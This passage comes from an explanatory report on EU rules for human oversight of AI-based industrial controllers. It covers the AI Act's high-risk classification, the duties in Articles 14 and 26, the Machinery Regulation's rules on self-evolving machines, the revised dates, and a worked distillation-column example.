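Those operators may have had very little practice. The NRC expects that some plants may go very long periods without anyone needing to work the reactor's controls by hand. Bainbridge's argument applies here in an extreme form, because the operator would have to improvise in a situation the designers had not foreseen, at a plant that had hardly ever needed an operator. The proposal would require employers to run programmes to keep operators proficient, but not to have a full simulator of the plant. They could use a partial simulator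 or the reactor itself, but both may be unable to reproduce a serious accident.

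## European rules on human oversight of AI controllers

In the United States, nuclear operators face lighter requirements if the reactor does not depend on them. The European Union's AI Act instead requires human oversight of every AI system it classes as high-risk, and the EU rewrote part of that classification in July 2026. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, has rules for machines that change their own behaviour.

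### When a controller counts as AI

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The outputs must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment, as a valve setting does. The inference requirement is important for controllers because a recital (an explanatory note at the start of the law) excludes systems that only execute rules written entirely by people.

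An ordinary PID loop normally falls outside the Act, because an engineer chooses the formula and the three gains, and the loop calculates the result. The Act does not mention PID control, so this is an inference from the recital, but a fairly safe one. The same reasoning would exclude MCAS, despite its part in the two 737 MAX crashes, because the definition depends on how a controller works, not on how dangerous it is.

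A reinforcement-learning (RL) policy is an AI system because training, rather than an engineer, produced the rule that turns measurements into actions. It remains one even if engineers freeze it after training, because the definition says only that a system "may" adapt in use. Model predictive control (MPC) is harder to classify. MPC that searches for the best actions using an engineer's equations resembles conventional optimisation, but MPC that uses a learned model looks much more like AI. The 2026 amendments add a list of technologies for the bodies that assess AI systems. The list includes "AI systems based on search and optimisation", so some optimisers can be AI systems, but it doesn't specify which ones.

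### How a controller becomes high-risk

A controller can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of where its owner uses it. Both routes depend on whether it is a safety component. Under the amended definition in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a component qualifies in either of two ways:

- its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property;
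- its failure or malfunction endangers them.

The provider, usually the company that developed the system, determines the intended purpose through its manuals, technical documents and advertising. A provider could therefore describe a controller as an energy saver to avoid the first test. The amendments exclude systems used only for non-safety aspects of tasks such as optimisation and automation, but under the second test, a system still qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety.

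The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) use home heating to show which AI systems count as safety components. A program that makes a gas boiler burn more efficiently has no safety purpose, but it is still a safety component if the boiler's design means that a malfunction could release carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. A thermostat that learns a family's routine usually is not one, because its failure leads only to discomfort or a higher bill. The Commission published the draft in May, before the final amendments, and its guidelines are not binding.

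A safety component of a product is high-risk only if EU product law requires an outside body to assess that product. Some laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow official standards closely. According to the European Commission, a product stays in the high-risk class even if its manufacturer takes that option.

The other route covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It does not cover chemical plants. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the draft, notes that a government must also have designated the organisation using the system as a "critical entity". The same program could therefore be high-risk at one water company but not at a smaller one.

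### Examples that pull in different directions

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples from the draft, defines safety components narrowly for this route to high-risk classification. It counts an AI system that controls the fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as high-risk, but not one that predicts the load on a network. A program like BCOOLER, which saves energy on cooling, probably wouldn't count either.

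Independent safety systems can help keep an AI system out of the high-risk class. The Commission excludes a program that predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline, partly because the existing safety systems work independently of it. This gives companies a reason to keep interlocks separate from AI, as the engineers did at Yokkaichi.

The examples for electricity grids are much less clear. An AI system that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it does so to support decisions about stability or shutdown, but not if it does so for an operator to check them, because it then only "enriches" the operator's decisions. A company that sells anomaly detection to a grid control room could plausibly describe its product either way.

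The Commission also excludes a program that warns operators of coming outages, on the grounds that a false warning does not cause an outage. The example does not discuss outages the program fails to predict, although the draft lists missed detections among the failures to consider for products. Operators who have received reliable warnings for two years may have stopped looking for trouble themselves, so a missed warning could do more harm than if they had never had the program.

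### What Article 14 requires of the provider

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The person assigned to this must be able to do five things, as far as appropriate and proportionate. The examples here apply them to an AI controller on a distillation column:

| What the person must be able to do | What it could involve on a column |
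|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Knowing which feeds the program never met in training, and seeing trends in both valves |
| Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | Practising with deliberately wrong recommendations |
| Interpret its output correctly | Seeing which level or flow led it to open a valve |
| Decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output | Setting either valve by hand |
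| Intervene, or stop it so that it comes to a halt in a safe state | One control that hands both valves to a tested fallback |

To meet the requirement in the last row, a process that cannot simply pause needs a working fallback as well as a stop button. If the program stops and leaves the steam valve wide open, the column keeps heating up. Google's data centres have an automatic fallback, while Yokkaichi relied on manual control.

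The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the user to put in place, or both. The measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action, so a controller at level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale can comply. The article's one strict approval rule covers remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. In most cases, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

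Human oversight is also meant to come after other protections. Article 9 requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then to control the risks that remain, and to give users information and, where appropriate, training. Oversight under Article 14 is meant particularly for the risks left after those steps. A provider who could add a pressure limit but instead relies on an operator to notice high pressure would have trouble justifying that choice.

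### What Article 26 requires of the plant

Article 26 sets the duties of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. It must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also:

- follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system;
- suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities if the system may present a risk;
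- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where it controls them;
- tell affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work.

Authority may be the most practical of these requirements. During the first run at Yokkaichi, operators phoned colleagues to ask whether they were allowed to stop the AI. Under Article 26, a plant with a high-risk controller should settle that question before operators start their shift, preferably with a written rule that nobody will blame them for a cautious stop.

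Article 26 does not set a minimum number of supervisors or a maximum response time. One well-qualified person could be responsible for so many systems that several failures would overwhelm them, as requests from Waymo's cars overwhelmed its remote staff. A regulator could argue that such a person lacks the necessary support, but could not cite a numerical limit in the law.

The definition of a deployer also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities. If a future insulin pump with a neural-network controller were high-risk, its manufacturer would have to meet Article 14. But a patient at home would not be a deployer, so nobody would have to ensure under Article 26 that the person supervising the pump was competent. The manufacturer would have to make up for this through design and training.

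### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The EU postponed the high-risk rules because the standards and national authorities needed to apply them were late. These dates are now in force:

| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26 for high-risk uses, including critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26 for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
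| Compliance for existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The original dates for the two groups of high-risk systems were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, so the delays are 16 and 12 months.

Systems already on the market or in service when the rules start to apply to them are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a type and model, so a provider that sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical ones afterwards. "Identical" is hard to define for a learning controller, because two plants could train different policies with the same software, and one plant could retrain its policy every night.

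Under the Act, a learning system that has passed an assessment does not need a new one for changes that the provider described in advance and the assessment covered. The FDA's change control plans for insulin controllers work in much the same way.

Article 4 already requires providers and deployers of AI controllers to take measures to develop their staff's understanding of AI, whether or not the system is high-risk. The amendments weakened this duty, and companies do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of understanding.

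### Machines that change their own behaviour

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the European Union's Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006. It covers machines with powered moving parts, such as robots, presses and compressors, and their safety components. It sets special requirements for control systems with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with varying levels of autonomy.

Such a system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. For example, a warehouse robot could learn a faster route through the aisles, but not to stop one metre from a person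 instead of two if the shorter distance might lead to a collision.

The control system must also record data on the safety-related decisions of software that performs a safety function, and these records must be kept for a year. A separate log of safety software versions must be kept for five years after each upload. An investigator could use both to find out which version of the software was running when a robot failed to stop, and what it had detected.

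Autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless forklifts, must have a supervisory function where relevant. The function must give a remote supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and warn of present or approaching danger. The supervisor can stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position, but cannot steer it through its normal work. The machine must not run when the function is off. The rules do not limit how many forklifts one person may supervise. They do not apply to robotaxis, which come under vehicle law, but they are stricter than Waymo's arrangement, in which no one has to be connected to a car while it drives.

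An outside body must assess any machine-learning component that has self-evolving behaviour and performs a safety function. It must also assess any machine that contains such a component, but only with respect to that component. A program that learns to save energy on a packaging line does not need this assessment if other equipment provides the safety functions. It is unclear whether "self-evolving" covers a control policy that is frozen before delivery. A company could argue that such a policy no longer evolves, and regulators could answer that its behaviour came from learning and is just as hard to predict from its code.

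### Why Article 14 no longer applies directly to machinery

Until July 2026, a high-risk AI system in a machine would have had to comply with both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The amendments moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where most of the Act's duties do not apply directly. The Commission must instead add matching health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes this change as moving the protection rather than removing it.

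That is broadly true of Article 14, which is among the provisions the Commission has to reflect. The others cover matters such as risk management, records, quality management and incident reports. Article 26 is not on the list, so a factory that uses a high-risk AI component in a machine may have no duty under the AI Act to assign competent people to oversee it. EU workplace law fills part of this gap by requiring employers to train workers to use their equipment, but it does not mention over-reliance on AI.

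Cars and aircraft were already under this indirect arrangement. Medical devices and pressure equipment remain directly under the AI Act, though the Commission can limit individual duties, including human oversight under Article 14, where product law gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases.

### A standard still in draft

Article 14 does not specify how to test whether oversight is effective, but a European standard is supposed to do so. A company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has officially listed, can presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

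The draft, prEN 18229-1, once covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and an entry from the Serbian standards institute, ISS, still describes it that way. The standards committee has since split it. Part 1, which went out for comment in May 2026, now covers only logging, according to the title page of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Human oversight moved to Part 3. The public comment period for that part ends on 7 October 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a notice from the German standards body.

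The standards organisations have missed two deadlines for the AI Act's standards, in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated on 21 October 2026, reports that they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Providers designing controllers for 2028 therefore have to work from the general wording of Article 14, with the draft as a guide that may still change.

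### Two valves on an invented column

Suppose a company in the Netherlands makes solvents in a 20,000-litre distillation column. A reinforcement learning (RL) program sets the steam and outlet valves every minute to save steam. The column normally runs at 4 bar and can withstand 8 bar. An interlock with its own sensor closes the steam supply at 7 bar, and another stops the feed if the liquid level gets too high. The column and its interlocks predate the program.

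The program is an AI system because it learned its policy. It is not part of critical infrastructure because solvent production is not on the list. EU law on pressure equipment requires outside assessment of a vessel this large that holds flammable gas, so the program is high-risk under the product route if it is a safety component of that equipment.

The program is meant to save steam, so it has no safety function. Its worst failure might be to hold the steam valve fully open. The pressure would rise to 7 bar, the interlock would close the steam supply, and the company would lose some product. If the interlocks cover every dangerous combination of valve settings, the program's failure endangers nobody. On these facts the program is probably not high-risk, so neither Article 14 nor Article 26 would apply. The company still has duties under workplace safety law and, if it stores enough dangerous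 material, under EU law on major industrial accidents.

The interlocks also have to work, and the program affects how often the plant needs them. Suppose the pressure interlock fails one time in 1,000. If human operators let the pressure reach 7 bar once in ten years, an unprotected overpressure would happen about once in 10,000 years. If the program let it reach 7 bar ten times a year, an unprotected overpressure would happen about once in 100 years, even though the interlock would be just as independent. The law does not set a rate at which a failure counts as endangering people. The European Commission requires only that the danger be more than a theoretical possibility, so the company should count how often the program triggers the interlocks.

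Changing one fact can alter the result:

| Change to the plant | Likely result |
|---|---|
| A PID loop replaces the RL program | Outside the AI Act |
| The program performs the pressure interlock's job | High-risk, with Article 14 from August 2028 |
| The program can cause a dangerous level that no interlock detects | It may be a safety component, and so high-risk |
| The site heats a town, its operator is a critical entity, and an AI system shuts down overheating boilers | High-risk, with Articles 14 and 26 from December 2027 |
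| The program is a safety component inside a compressor sold as a machine | Machinery Regulation, with AI requirements due by August 2028 |

Responsibility for the program can pass from the company that trained it to the company that uses it. The solvent maker would become the provider of a high-risk system if it bought the program to save energy and then used it in place of the interlock. The original supplier would normally have to cooperate and disclose known limitations and ways the program can fail. Under the amended rules, the supplier is exempt from that duty if it clearly specified that its product was not to be turned into a high-risk system, which gives suppliers of general-purpose control software a reason to include that restriction in their manuals.

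### Does the law expect too much of the supervisor?

The main criticism of Article 14 is that it relies on a competent, attentive person, when experiments show that even experienced people miss failures in automation they have come to trust. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, argued in a 2025 paper that many common assumptions about human oversight of automated decisions are too optimistic. A plant's managers might give a trained operator a stop button and conclude that they have dealt with the risk, even though the operator could still miss a failure.

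Defenders of Article 14 can point out that it mentions automation bias by name, which is unusual in legislation. It also allows safeguards built into the system, so providers need not rely on the operator staying alert. For example, a controller could automatically hand control to the operator when its sensors disagree, or show a forecast beside each unusual move. Together with the duty to reduce risks through design first, this makes Article 14 considerably better than a rule that only requires a human in the loop.

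The article only requires the person to be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely. This requirement is weak because instructing people about automation bias does not prevent it. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that the law puts the duty mainly on providers, although the workplace also causes over-reliance, and that authorities would struggle to enforce a requirement about awareness. They want the standards to draw on current research and hold both providers and deployers accountable.

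A standard could give companies a way to test operators' awareness. It might require operators to practise on a simulator that introduces faults into the AI's output, because people who have seen such faults check more carefully afterwards. It might also require the provider to report how many of those faults typical operators caught and how long they took. Without such a test, a provider could meet the wording of Article 14 with a warning in the manual and, like Boeing, rely on operators to respond in a way it had not tested.

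### Control during operation and oversight afterwards

Article 14 is titled "Human oversight", but overriding an output and stopping a system are closer to what engineers would call control. David Manheim and Aidan Homewood, in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025), argue that mixing the two leads to unrealistic rules. They use "control" for operational measures taken beforehand or in real time to prevent a failure, and "oversight" for reviewing what happened, correcting it and setting policy. Gaube and colleagues make a similar distinction but call both oversight.

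The distinction matters for fast controllers because a person can stop the solvent column's program but cannot judge 1,440 pairs of valve settings a day. Operating limits and interlocks have to control the individual moves. People are well suited to examining a month of records, noticing that the program triggers the pressure interlock every Tuesday, and having the program retrained or removed. A company that takes Article 14 to mean only a person at a screen would spend its money on a weaker safeguard than this review of records.

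The AI Act provides for the slower kind of oversight, though mostly outside Article 14. High-risk systems must produce logs, providers must monitor the systems after sale, and deployers must report problems. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for this purpose. A plant that deleted its logs after six months would have trouble tracing a fault that had built up over a year.
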